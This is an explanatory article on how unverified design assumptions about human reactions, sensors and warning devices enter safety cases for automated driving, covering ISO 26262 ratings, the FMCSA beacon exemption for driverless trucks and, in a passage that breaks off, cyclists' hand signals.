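# Unverified design assumptions in safety cases for automated driving

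## How a design assumption enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a supervising driver, and its developer needs a safety case to justify putting the vehicle on public roads. Test results support much of the argument. Other parts rest on design assumptions, which are things the designers took to be true about people, sensors or surroundings because they had to make decisions before they had results. These assumptions remain unverified until evidence supports them.

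Mohan's licentiate thesis at KTH in Stockholm, *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2018), grew out of work with the truck maker Scania. It traces the problem to the work of architects, the engineers who decide which components a vehicle has and how they work together. Architects set the design of a vehicle platform for years ahead, mostly by manual methods and agreement among stakeholders, and often before anyone has concrete test results. Mohan's examples are how other road users will react when an automated vehicle switches on its hazard lights, what conflicting hand signals from cyclists mean, the expectation that every emergency vehicle will broadcast its position by radio (which would make a set of microphones unnecessary), and a side camera that serves as a radar's backup in the safety argument but might be blinded by water spray.

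Some of these assumptions may well turn out to be true. Mohan worries that the safety argument depends on them whether or not anyone wrote them down, and that assumptions nobody follows up can raise costs or reduce safety. The thesis therefore proposes ATRIUM, a process for architecting when information is uncertain. Agreement among experienced people served the industry well enough while a human driver was ready to handle whatever the architects had missed.

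### From the item to its requirements

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, a safety case consists of safety requirements, evidence that the vehicle meets them, and an argument that links the evidence to the requirements and explains why the requirements are complete. The evidence comes from work products, which are the analyses, specifications and test reports produced during development. A false assumption can therefore invalidate the reasoning that connects these documents even if each one is correct.

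Functional safety here means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* available to Mohan did not apply to heavy goods vehicles. The second edition (2018) added requirements for trucks and buses. Its third part covers the concept phase, in which engineers work from what the system should do and do not yet need a detailed design.

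The team begins by defining the item, which is the system or group of systems under analysis. The definition covers the item's functions, its boundary and what it needs from the rest of the vehicle. Assumptions already enter at this stage. If the team does not know how much force or torque an actuator will deliver, ISO allows it to assume a value, which later influences how severe and how controllable the team judges a failure to be.

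In the hazard analysis, which comes next, the engineers ask how the item could malfunction and what the vehicle would then do. Full braking for no reason, for example, is a hazard. Combined with a situation in which it could hurt someone, such as driving on a motorway with a car close behind, it is a hazardous event. The team must leave out every safety mechanism inside the item, even those already present in an earlier model. They may take account of measures outside the item if these are available and sufficiently independent of it. ISO's example is electronic stability control, which can make a chassis failure easier for the driver to handle.

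The team then rates each hazardous event on three scales.

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) and concerns the situation, not the failure. Where the team measures it by duration, E4 means more than 10% of average operating time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and estimates whether the driver or others involved could avoid the harm once the event has begun.

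ISO attaches percentages to the controllability classes in an informative annex. In C1, "simply controllable", more than 99% of average drivers or other traffic participants can avoid harm. In C2, "normally controllable", between 90% and 99% can. In C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable", fewer than 90% can. C0, "controllable in general", has no figure, and an event in that class needs no further rating.

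Writers on the subject often drop the words "or other traffic participants" from the definition of controllability. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes controllability as the ability of an average driver, and *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition that mentions only the driver. ISO's requirement refers to the driver "or other persons involved in the operational situation", so a pedestrian who jumps clear or another motorist who brakes in time also counts. If nobody is at the wheel, only the reactions of these other people could count towards controllability.

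The three ratings together give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the resulting safety requirement. The levels run from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D, the most demanding. If the result is QM (quality management) instead, ordinary quality processes suffice and ISO 26262 imposes no further requirements.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
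|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The table's ratings follow from the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Until the result reaches QM, one step in controllability therefore changes it as much as one step in severity. This means that a one-class change in an opinion about how people react has the same effect as the difference between an injury that the victim will probably survive and one that may kill.

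For every hazardous event with an ASIL, the team writes a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "prevent unintended full braking". The goal takes the ASIL of the event. The team then derives functional safety requirements from the goals and allocates them to the elements of a preliminary architecture, a first sketch of the item's functional parts. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its goal, and engineers must develop the element that implements it to that level. ISO expects the sketch to be immature and allows the team to use "preliminary architectural assumptions" in place of what it does not know yet.

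### A belief about following drivers

In a hypothetical case, a fault makes a driverless truck brake fully on a motorway when it has no need to. A rear-end collision at that speed can kill, so the team rates severity S3. A long-haul truck spends well over a tenth of its operating time on motorways, and the team judges that other vehicles are behind it for most of that time, so it rates exposure E4. The team must still rate controllability, which depends on the people driving behind the truck because the truck itself has no driver.

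If the team believes that more than 99% of following drivers would brake or steer clear, the rating is C1 and the table gives ASIL B. If the team puts the share between 90% and 99%, the rating is C2 and the result is ASIL C. If it puts the share below 90%, the rating is C3 and the result is ASIL D.

The truck is the same in all these versions, but the safety goal takes its ASIL from this judgement, and so does every component that inherits a requirement from the goal: the sensing software that might report a phantom obstacle, the computer that decides to brake, the brake controller, and possibly the network between them. If the team cannot show that two elements are free from interference with each other, ISO requires both to meet the higher of their levels, so one rating can affect parts it did not originally cover. Developing to a higher ASIL costs more, as Mohan points out, so a team under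 budget pressure has a reason to be optimistic about how well following drivers will react.

ISO requires several checks against that temptation. If there is reasonable doubt about a rating, the team must choose the higher class. It must account for foreseeable misbehaviour, and ISO's example is drivers who fail to keep the required distance from the vehicle in front. It must identify every assumption that bears on the ASIL, including assumed actions of the driver or persons at risk, even for events rated QM. If the rating relies on someone's action, the team must specify that action in the functional safety concept, along with the means available to the person to carry it out. Finally, it must validate the assumptions on the integrated item.

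As written, this is close to what Mohan asks for, but the validation comes late. It needs an integrated item, and by the time one exists the team has chosen components, signed suppliers and developed a lot of software to the level that the assumption allowed. If the team then learns that C1 should have been C3, it has a brake controller built to ASIL B for a safety goal that needed ASIL D. The checks also work only on assumptions that somebody noticed making, and controllability is hard to rate in the first place.

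### What goes when the driver goes

In an ordinary car, most controllability credit comes from the driver. An analysis published in August 2018 by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA and the Volpe transport research centre shows the effect of withdrawing that credit. It examines a generic lane-centring system, which steers to keep a vehicle in its lane, at each of the five levels of driving automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task but may ask a person to take over. At Level 4, it needs no such person within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. At Level 5, the system has no such limits.

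The analysts found five vehicle-level hazards, including steering too little to stay in the lane and switching off without warning. They rated four of the five ASIL B with an engaged driver, but ASIL D with a disengaged Level 2 driver and at all higher automation levels. They rated the fifth, steering too hard, ASIL D in every case. Since the analysts assumed the same basic architecture at every automation level, the increase of two ASILs came from their assumptions about the driver. They had some evidence for the distinction. One study found that a disengaged driver needs about 700 milliseconds to steer after a lane-departure warning, and others suggested that attention takes about ten seconds to return to the road.

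For Levels 4 and 5, the analysts found no clear guidance in the edition of the standard then in force. They chose C3, the most conservative class, because some of these vehicles would have no steering wheel or pedals. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* also generally raises the rating to C3 from Level 3 upward, because the person on board may be blind, disabled or untrained. The second edition of the standard, published a few months after the NHTSA analysis, lists highly automated functions with the driver out of the loop among its examples of C3. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls controllability for uncrewed vehicles "potentially problematic".

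A blanket C3 rating has the advantage of requiring no assumption about how anyone will react. It suits lane departure, where a person in the vehicle's path can often do little. It is harder to maintain when the outcome depends on other people, as when an automated truck has stopped and traffic must steer around it. A team can then reasonably argue that most drivers will cope, but that argument again relies on an assumption about how other people will react.

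The driver also detects faults and events outside the vehicle. In Mohan's example, software may detect a short circuit in the infotainment system at once, but only a well-placed sensor can detect a fire that it starts, whereas a driver would smell the smoke. A driver hears a siren and knows roughly where it comes from. Designers of older components relied on this kind of detection without having to say so. Designers who reuse these components in an automated vehicle must analyse them again, because nobody is there to notice a fault and because the components now inherit higher ASILs than their makers planned for.

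After a fault, an ADS must also be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without relying on a human driver to pull over. This condition is a stable and usually stopped state for use when the ADS cannot continue the trip. According to Mohan, this requires redundant measures across most of the system, so that no single fault can prevent the vehicle from reaching that state.

Shinde and colleagues, half of whom work at the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, want to make that ability measurable and propose two additions to controllability. Predictability is the extent to which other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they must commit to a response. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition before the fault causes harm. Its classes range from T0, a seamless and fully redundant transition,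 to T3, no achievable fallback. A class applies only to a stated kind of fault and a stated part of the operational design domain. The evidence must give a lower confidence bound on the success rate, because a percentage alone doesn't show how many trials it is based on.

Their most useful idea for present purposes is a measure of the distance between what the architects claimed and what tests support:

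ΔT = T(achievable) − T(designed)

Suppose the design claim is that the truck can dependably pull over to the shoulder (class T1). Tests on a stretch where parked vehicles block the shoulder show that the truck can often only stop in its lane (class T2). The gap between the two classes, ΔT, is then 1, and the developer must qualify the claim, test further or exclude such roads from the operational design domain. A gap of 2 or more makes the claim invalid for those conditions unless the design or the domain changes. Shinde and colleagues regard a positive gap as routine early in testing, which seems right. They insist on reporting the gap separately for each condition, so that an average doesn't hide poor results on a particular stretch of road.

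The proposal fits less well into the ASIL calculation. Shinde and colleagues present transferability as a sub-dimension of controllability within the risk assessment. But a fallback that belongs to the item is a safety mechanism, and ISO requires the team to leave such mechanisms out when it rates a hazardous event. Otherwise the team would count the fallback twice, once to lower the ASIL and again to satisfy the safety goal. This problem does not arise when the measure is used as evidence that the vehicle meets its safety goal.

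### A belief about sensors

Assumptions about equipment can also affect the ratings. NHTSA's analysts observe that an unintended sideways movement may receive a lower ASIL when a brake failure causes it than when a steering failure does, because engineers analyzing the brakes assume that the steering works. More often, an assumption about sensors enters the safety case after the ratings, when the team allocates requirements to components and claims that two of them back each other up.

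Under ISO's ASIL decomposition, a team may replace one requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels if sufficiently independent elements can each fulfil the original requirement alone. Under the permitted splits Mohan lists, an ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A. An ASIL C requirement can become one at B and one at A, and an ASIL B requirement can become two at A. Engineers keep the original level in brackets, so "ASIL B (D)" marks a B requirement that came from a D requirement.

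A modern camera with its image-recognition software may be too complex to develop to ASIL D, and a radar from an existing product line may predate the standard. If the team can argue that the camera and radar independently monitor the same area beside the truck, each may need only ASIL B for the task of detecting a vehicle there.

That argument depends on at least two assumptions. The first is that the components are independent, meaning that a failure of one does not make failure of the other more likely. ISO points to an analysis of dependent failures as the way to verify this. The second concerns availability, the share of operating time during which a component can do its job. It is easier to overlook because a diagram of the architecture always shows two sensors. Whenever one of them cannot see, a requirement that began as ASIL D depends on a single component that engineers developed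 to ASIL B. An architect who has no field data on rain, dirt or low sun has to assume how often this will happen.

### Hazards without a fault

A camera can produce a useless picture in spray even when its electronics work and its software runs as specified. ISO 26262 does not cover a hazard that arises from this limitation alone, because the standard addresses malfunctions and assumes that the intended function is safe.

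ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), addresses the remaining hazards, which come from functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in the specification or limits on what the technology can do, and they become dangerous when a triggering condition activates them. For the camera, the insufficiency is its limited ability to see through water, and the triggering condition is the spray. A system whose specification omits an uncommon road sign also has an insufficiency, but it has no effect until the vehicle encounters that sign. The standard also includes a counterpart to the failure of a backup, the "multiple-point functional insufficiency", in which one element's weakness leads to hazardous behaviour only together with weaknesses in others.

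ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 complement each other, and a single assumption can fall under both. For example, the assumption that one sensor is good enough without the other is analysed under ISO 26262 if the other sensor has lost power, and under ISO 21448 if it is working but cannot see. Like ISO 26262, ISO 21448 treats a person's inability to control a hazardous event as a factor contributing to harm, so a developer who has traced a hazard to spray or an unfamiliar sign must still judge what the people nearby will be able to do.

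## Warning lights on stopped driverless trucks

When a truck breaks down on an American highway, its driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out warning devices at prescribed points behind and in front of the vehicle. The driver can use three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (flares). Special placement rules apply if the truck has stopped within 500 feet of a curve or hilltop that could block the view.

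A driverless truck carries nobody who could set out warning triangles. Waymo and Aurora, two American developers of automated vehicles, therefore asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, to let flashing amber lights on the cab replace the triangles. FMCSA published the request in March 2023 and refused it in December 2024. In October 2026 it granted Aurora a more tightly specified version of the request.

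The request depended on the assumption that approaching drivers react at least as well to beacons as to triangles. Mohan had listed how people react to an automated vehicle's hazard lights among the things architects take for granted. This reaction matters most after a truck has stopped, because then only the approaching drivers can prevent a collision. Such assumptions usually stay in a company's own documents, but this one was part of a request for a regulator's permission, so much of the evidence and argument over it is public.

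By law, FMCSA may grant an exemption only if the exemption would probably keep the road at least as safe as the existing rule does, and the applicant must supply the evidence.

### Two experiments with passing drivers

Waymo and Aurora each submitted one report, both from 2022. FMCSA's notice of refusal, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), describes both reports in detail.

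Erin Mabry and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the Waymo-sponsored study. On a closed test track, 48 people, 24 by day and 24 at night, drove towards a stopped truck. The truck stood on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, or on the right shoulder after a curve, and displayed either triangles or beacons mounted 110 inches (2.8 metres) above the ground. The researchers recorded whether drivers detected the truck, recognised it and responded appropriately. They concluded that participants preferred beacons as a sign that a truck had stopped.

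Aurora ran its own study on Interstate 45 in Texas. Its staff parked a truck on the right shoulder, and sensors on the truck recorded the reactions of more than 7,000 passing vehicles, whose drivers did not know about the study. The team used beacons for eight minutes, then triangles for another eight. It did this on a straight stretch, on a left curve, on a right curve and beyond the crest of a hill, by day and at night. Aurora reported that motorists responded to the two devices in similar proportions and at similar distances, and that similar proportions moved further away from the truck.

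The two designs make up for some of each other's weaknesses. On the track, researchers could establish whether a driver had noticed the truck, but there were few drivers and they knew they were in an experiment. On the highway, many drivers were observed behaving naturally, but a sensor on the truck cannot record what a motorist saw. Neither design provides much evidence about the drivers who matter most, the rare ones who are drowsy, drunk or looking at a phone. There are so few of them that an average taken over thousands of vehicles would not visibly change even if they all hit the truck.

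It is also difficult to show that one device is "at least as good" as another. A small study will often find no clear difference simply because it is small. Researchers who want to show equivalence therefore decide in advance on the largest shortfall they would tolerate, and collect enough data to rule out anything worse. FMCSA mentions no such limit for either study in its account.

### The missing baseline

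FMCSA's most damaging objection, which a lighting suppliers' institute had raised in the public comments, was that neither study measured how drivers react to a stopped truck with no warning device. In one set of observations on the track, drivers changed their behaviour in 11 of 12 encounters with the beacons and in 12 of 12 with the triangles. But a large truck with its hazard lights flashing is conspicuous, and if drivers would have reacted to it about as often without either device, the experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of either one.

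Warning triangles stand both behind and in front of a stopped truck. The beacons are on the cab, so a driver approaching from behind may see the back of the trailer first. Waymo and Aurora maintained that the beacons are visible from behind, but neither study included photographs or video to show when the truck, the beacon or the triangle came into view.

A developer would need the same baseline for its own safety case. To rate the controllability of a hazardous event in which the truck stops in a lane and the beacons fail to light, the developer must estimate how many approaching drivers would avoid an unlit or partly lit truck. Both studies left out this condition.

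It also bears on the applicants' best argument. In April 2023, in a reply of two and a half pages to the public comments, they pointed out that beacons come on immediately, while triangles may take up to ten minutes to appear. This is a real advantage, and a simple calculation shows how much it could be worth. Let r₀ be the risk of a crash per minute with only the hazard lights on, r_T the risk with triangles out, and r_B the risk with beacons. For a stop of L minutes in which the driver sets out the triangles after t minutes, the total risks are:

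Triangles: t × r₀ + (L − t) × r_T

Beacons: L × r_B

In a 30-minute stop with the triangles out after ten minutes, beacons would match the triangles' total benefit if they delivered two thirds as much per minute, assuming steady traffic and beacons that light at once. But the benefit of either device is its improvement on r₀, and without a value for that baseline nobody can say whether beacons deliver two thirds of the triangles' benefit per minute, all of it or none.

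### Curves and small numbers

The beacons did worst on the test track by day, when the truck stood on the shoulder after a curve. Only 9 of 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck with beacons, compared with all 12 for the truck with triangles. At night, FMCSA could not tell from the data whether drivers had missed the beacon truck at the curve once or twice in 12 encounters.

FMCSA wrote that the beacons had performed significantly worse in the daytime runs. Statistically the evidence is weaker than that. Suppose the two groups consisted of different people, the choice of device made no difference, and three of the 24 drivers were going to miss the truck anyway. All three would then fall into the beacon group by chance about one time in nine. This does not rescue the assumption, though. A result of 9 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 43% and 95%,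 and a developer who wants to rely on drivers noticing the truck cannot do much with a range like that. (Even 12 out of 12 falls far short of demonstrating the 99% in ISO's class C1.)

The beacon's position is also a reason to expect trouble at curves. A driver can carry a triangle back to where approaching traffic will see it, but the beacon stays on the cab. FMCSA noted that the beacon's warning must also reach further, because the beacon is further from approaching motorists. If a triangle stands 100 feet behind the trailer, for example, and the beacon is 60 feet ahead of the trailer's rear, the light must reach 160 feet further to give the same notice. A car at 75 miles per hour covers that distance in about a second and a half.

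Waymo and Aurora replied that both studies had tested beacons on or after curves, that Aurora had also tested them beyond a hilltop, and that the beacons' height on the cab made them effective. FMCSA was not persuaded that the curves had been sharp enough to matter. Neither study's maps showed an obviously sharp bend, and the left curve on Interstate 45 appeared to have a posted limit of 75 miles per hour, which a blind curve would not have.

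In Aurora's highway results, the beacons drew a 2.75% higher percentage of responses than the triangles overall. But FMCSA found that the beacons did slightly worse in five of the eight combinations of road layout and lighting.

| Road layout | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Triangles ahead | Triangles ahead |
| Left curve | Triangles ahead | Beacons ahead |
| Right curve | Beacons ahead | Triangles ahead |
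| Beyond a crest | Beacons ahead | Triangles ahead |

FMCSA concluded that this did not support Aurora's claim that beacons were equal or better. That is fair, but the pattern does not show that beacons are worse either. If the devices were equally good, beacons would still do worse in at least five of eight comparisons more than a third of the time. On three of the four layouts, the device that did better also changed between day and night, which looks more like noise than a property of the lights.

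The small amount of data explains much of this. FMCSA counted about 64 minutes of observation with beacons across all eight scenarios, and just over two hours for both devices together. The study included more than 7,000 vehicles, which is only about 440 for each device in each scenario if they were spread evenly. If about half of those responded, chance alone could produce a difference of six or seven percentage points, and a larger one if vehicles travel in groups and copy each other.

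The schedule was a problem that more vehicles would not have solved. By FMCSA's description, the team always ran the beacons first and the triangles in the next eight minutes. If traffic became heavier or faster in between, the change would look like an effect of the device. Several short blocks in random order would have been a better use of the same two hours. FMCSA also noted Aurora's remark that some motorists may have reacted before they came within sensor range. This could hide an advantage of either device. For example, if tall beacons attract attention from further away, the study may have missed the reactions that would have shown it.

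Participants' opinions were also unclear. The Virginia Tech team concluded that drivers preferred the beacons, but 8 out of 10 participants who answered which device was better for signalling a stopped truck chose triangles. The researchers acknowledged that participants' unfamiliarity with the beacons may have affected their behaviour. People may look longer at a strange light or fail to understand it, and the effect may fade once thousands of trucks carry one.

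### From a tested light to a whole industry

Even a perfect result would have applied only to the lights on those two trucks, but Waymo and Aurora had asked for an exemption covering every company running Level 4 trucks anywhere in the country. They proposed at least one rear-facing light on each side of the cab, between the top of the mirror and the top of the cab, and at least one facing forward. They also wanted permission for "any configuration of similar effectiveness". FMCSA feared that operators would decide for themselves that their own lights were similarly effective.

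Its notice lists conditions that the studies did not cover. Neither report described the weather or compared trailers of different heights, although a box trailer taller than the tractor can hide a light that would be visible above a flatbed. Commenters asked what would happen if the truck lay on its side, and the applicants had no data on that.

In both studies, a human apparently switched on the hazard lights and beacons, and in Aurora's, a human driver apparently also parked the truck. The results therefore could not show that an ADS would recognise the need for a warning and give it in time. This gap is substantial for an automated truck because the fault that forces it to stop may also affect the beacons. The applicants replied that designers can and should avoid a single point of power failure, for instance by using two separate power supplies, and that existing warning devices can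 fail too. Both points are reasonable, but FMCSA noted that the applicants gave no evidence for them. The independence of two power supplies is also a design assumption until somebody has analysed what could disable both.

Of the 51 public comments, 25 were in favour, 25 expressed concern and one was neutral. Supporters, including the American Trucking Associations and several developers of automated trucks, stressed the danger to people who walk along a highway to put out triangles. FMCSA agreed that avoiding this danger was a promising benefit but gave it no weight in the decision because, apart from tests of the beacons, the applicants had requested the exemption for trucks that would have no driver to put at risk.

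FMCSA left the door open to a request for better-defined beacons, named companies and particular locations.

### Ten hours without a crash

The position changed within a year, when FMCSA (2025) granted Aurora a three-month waiver from 10 October 2025, to be reissued unless a violation or safety problem emerged. CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025), a trade-press report of 23 October, noted that the agency had not yet published the waiver in the Federal Register. FMCSA reissued the waiver in January, April and July 2026, keeping it in force without a break until 9 October. Other companies could use it after notifying the agency, and Kodiak Robotics did.

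In April 2026 the agency published Aurora's application for a full five-year exemption. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), Aurora again relied on the two studies from 2022 and added its record under the first waiver, from October to January. In that period 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles, and their beacons were on for nearly ten hours in total. Aurora reported no faults, malfunctions or power problems, and no collisions while a truck was stopped with its beacons on.

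This is useful evidence that the equipment works. It partly answers the objection that nobody had shown beacons operating on automated trucks, although ten hours across 34 trucks is an average of only about 18 minutes per truck. It provides very little evidence about approaching drivers.

The reason is the number of hours. If crashes occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour of beacon use, the probability of seeing none in T hours is:

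P(no crashes) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate λ is the rate at which the probability of no crashes in T hours is 5%. This gives λ = 3.0 / T, known as the rule of three. For ten hours without a crash, the upper bound is 0.3 crashes per hour, or one crash for every three hours and twenty minutes that a truck stands at the roadside with its beacons flashing.

Nobody believes the true rate is anywhere near that high, but this confidence comes from general experience of traffic, and the ten hours add very little to it. Even if the beacons had doubled or tripled the risk, the record would almost certainly have been just as clean. The 500,000 miles do not help, because the trucks drove nearly all of them with the beacons off.

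To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one crash per 1,000 hours, Aurora would need about 3,000 hours of beacon use without a crash. At the pace of the first waiver, this would take 75 years. Aurora told the agency that it had 109 heavy trucks, expected to have more than 200 equipped for Level 4 by the end of 2026, and could have thousands within five years. If each truck used its beacons as often as the original 34 did, a fleet of 200 would need almost 13 years and a fleet of 2,000 about 15 months. The evidence could therefore become reasonably strong during the exemption, but mostly after large numbers of the trucks are already on the road. Aurora would also need the corresponding crash rate for triangles to interpret the rate for beacons.

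Counting crashes also yields little information when they are this rare. Aurora's 2022 study showed that a parked truck can record how passing vehicles slow down or move over. On a road as busy as that stretch of Interstate 45, more than 30,000 vehicles would pass the truck in ten hours. FMCSA mentions reliability and collisions in its summary of the waiver record, but no data of this kind. Reactions are an imperfect substitute for crashes, but they would have been a much stronger test of the assumption than the absence of recorded crashes.

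### The exemption of October 2026

FMCSA granted the exemption for five years from 7 October 2026. Cruz (2026) sets out the conditions in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*. The beacons must flash amber light forwards and backwards from designated points on the cab, reach a specified brightness and have redundant power. They must come on as soon as possible and within five minutes, and stay on with the hazard lights while the truck is stopped. Operators may use them only within each vehicle's validated operating area and may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Operators must also report to the agency every year, and within five days of certain accidents in which the beacons were on or should have been.

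The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who run their own vehicles, opposed the request, arguing that the evidence did not reflect the wide range of weather, light, traffic and road conditions that trucks face. Other groups repeated the concerns about curves, hills and trailers that block the light. Some comments that CDLLife collected from the docket supported the request. The Texas Trucking Association considered beacons at least as effective as the current devices, and wanted FMCSA to use the exemption to monitor how well they work, with the aim of allowing them on all trucks.

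According to Cruz, FMCSA decided that Aurora's earlier studies and test data, combined with the new requirements and controls, ensure safety at least equal to that of traditional devices. The agency also emphasised that drivers would no longer have to walk into traffic with triangles, a benefit it had set aside in 2024. This benefit is more relevant now because Aurora's new application covers Level 4 trucks with a human driver on board, but it still does not protect motorists approaching from behind.

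A comparison of the refusal with the later conditions shows which objections Aurora and the agency dealt with.

| Objection in December 2024 | Response by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Height and arrangement of the lights too vague | Designated mounting points and a brightness requirement |
| No evidence on electrical failure | Redundant power; no faults reported in nearly ten hours of use |
| No evidence that the ADS gives the warning in time | A limit of five minutes; beacons in use on Level 4 trucks |
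| Unspecified companies, anywhere in the country | Written notice from each company; validated operating areas only |
| No baseline without a warning device | The same two studies |
| Poorer detection after a curve by day | The same two studies |
| Too little observation of motorists | The same two studies, and a crash count |

The new conditions cover the equipment and who may use it fairly well. The application's only new evidence on how people react to the equipment was the crash count, added to evidence FMCSA had found insufficient in 2024. Cruz mentions no new experiment with motorists. An agency may reasonably accept weaker evidence for a narrower permission with reporting duties attached. Still, daily operation now depends on the assumption that approaching drivers respond at least as well to beacons, which was previously an obstacle to permission and has not been tested much further.

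FMCSA will need years to learn anything from the annual reports if they only list crashes. It could answer OOIDA's complaint much sooner if the reports included records of how vehicles approached each stopped truck, sorted by curve, weather and trailer type.

### Cars that stop in their lane

A truck parked on the shoulder is in some ways an easier case than an automated car that stops in its own lane. The car gives the driver behind much less time to react, and at first that driver sees a vehicle that is still moving.

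UN Regulation No. 157, under which many countries approve automated lane-keeping systems, requires the system to signal for the hazard lights when it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre to bring the car to a stop. These are Level 3 systems, so the car first asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. If nobody responds, the system begins the manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The system must also signal for the hazard lights if an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking to avoid a collision, leaves the car at a standstill.

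During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system should normally aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. This limit sets the shortest warning a following driver gets in an ordinary case. From 60 km/h, the original maximum speed for these systems, a car braking at the limit stops in about 4 seconds and 35 metres. From 130 km/h, which a later amendment allows, it needs about 9 seconds and 163 metres. The hazard lights flash throughout the manoeuvre, whereas a truck's warning triangles can only be set out after it has stopped.

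The rule ensures that the lights come on early, but their benefit depends on how the following driver interprets them. People also use hazard lights when they double-park, tow another car or reach the end of a queue, so a driver who sees them knows to be careful but not that the car ahead is about to stop in a live lane. Some drivers will brake at once, while others may wait to see what happens or swerve into the next lane, creating a different hazard. An architect who expects the lights to make following drivers brake sooner is making the kind of assumption Mohan described.

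Because a braking car already shows its brake lights, a test of that assumption would have to compare following drivers who see only brake lights with others who also see hazard lights, and measure how soon each group slows down or changes lane. The beacon studies lacked this comparison. The two truck studies cannot replace such a test, because they observed motorists who came upon a truck that had already stopped.

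### Lights that say who is driving

Triangles, beacons and hazard lights signal to other drivers that something is wrong. In October 2026 NHTSA proposed a light that would instead signal that no human is driving. Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026) describes one or two cyan lamps on the front, sides and rear of the vehicle, at least 15 inches above the ground. The lamps are meant to help police and other road users distinguish automated vehicles from human-driven ones. Trucks could carry them too, according to Garner-Bunch's *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (2026).

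Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the cyan lamps would be optional and would burn steadily, only while nobody is expected to watch the road. NHTSA wants a common standard so that manufacturers do not each invent their own signal and confuse or distract people. The comment period ran until 25 November, according to the list of related documents in PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting* (2026).

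A single colour is clearly better than five competing ones. But manufacturers may leave the lamps off, so a driver who learned to rely on cyan lights would mistake any driverless vehicle without them for one with a human at the wheel.

The lamps could make other road users behave more or less safely. A motorist who sees them might keep a greater distance, which would help if the vehicle brakes unexpectedly, or might cut in front, confident that a computer will always give way. A pedestrian might stop seeking eye contact with an absent driver, or might step out too readily. Claims Journal gives NHTSA's reasons for the colour but mentions no trial of how motorists or pedestrians respond to it. A developer therefore could not use the proposal by itself to justify a lower rating for any hazardous event.

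A driver approaching a broken-down truck at night might see hazard lights, amber beacons flashing at a different rate, and a steady cyan lamp that most people have not yet learned to read. The cyan lamp might help the driver understand why nobody has put out triangles, or it might distract from the more urgent fact that the truck is not moving. Aurora and the Virginia Tech team collected their data four years before NHTSA proposed the lamp, so a developer who fits it to a truck with beacons will need to test the combination.

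## Hand signals from cyclists and traffic officers

Warning lights depend on people to interpret them, whereas the ADS must interpret hand signals itself. It must decide what to do when a cyclist holds out an arm before a turn, or when an officer waves one queue forward and holds another back. Mohan used the example of a cyclist giving conflicting signals because the way a system interprets them affects how controllable a hazardous event appears to be.

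A designer who wants to use hand signals assumes that people give them, that the signals have the meanings set out in the traffic rules, and that the system recognises them correctly. Each assumption can fail even if the others hold. Perfect recognition is little help in a city where hardly anyone signals, and a cyclist's correct signal is no help if the software has learned only another country's signals.

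### A cyclist who points right and moves left

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 40 km/h in a country that drives on the right. It comes up behind a cyclist who is riding at 15 km/h with their right arm out. The system classifies this as a right-turn signal, predicts that the cyclist will leave the road at the next corner, and plans to pass on the left without slowing down. But the cyclist was pointing out a pothole to a friend, and moves left to avoid it. If the car is 14 metres behind at that moment, it will close the gap in about two seconds.

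With no driver in the car, the team rating this event can credit only the cyclist with preventing the collision, by swerving back or stopping. At severity S3 and exposure E3, the event gets ASIL B if the team believes at least 90% of cyclists would manage this (C2), and ASIL C if it believes fewer would (C3). This rating applies if a fault caused the misreading. If the recogniser had never learned to tell a pothole warning from a turn signal, ISO 21448 applies instead and there is no ASIL, but the team must still estimate how many cyclists would avoid the collision.

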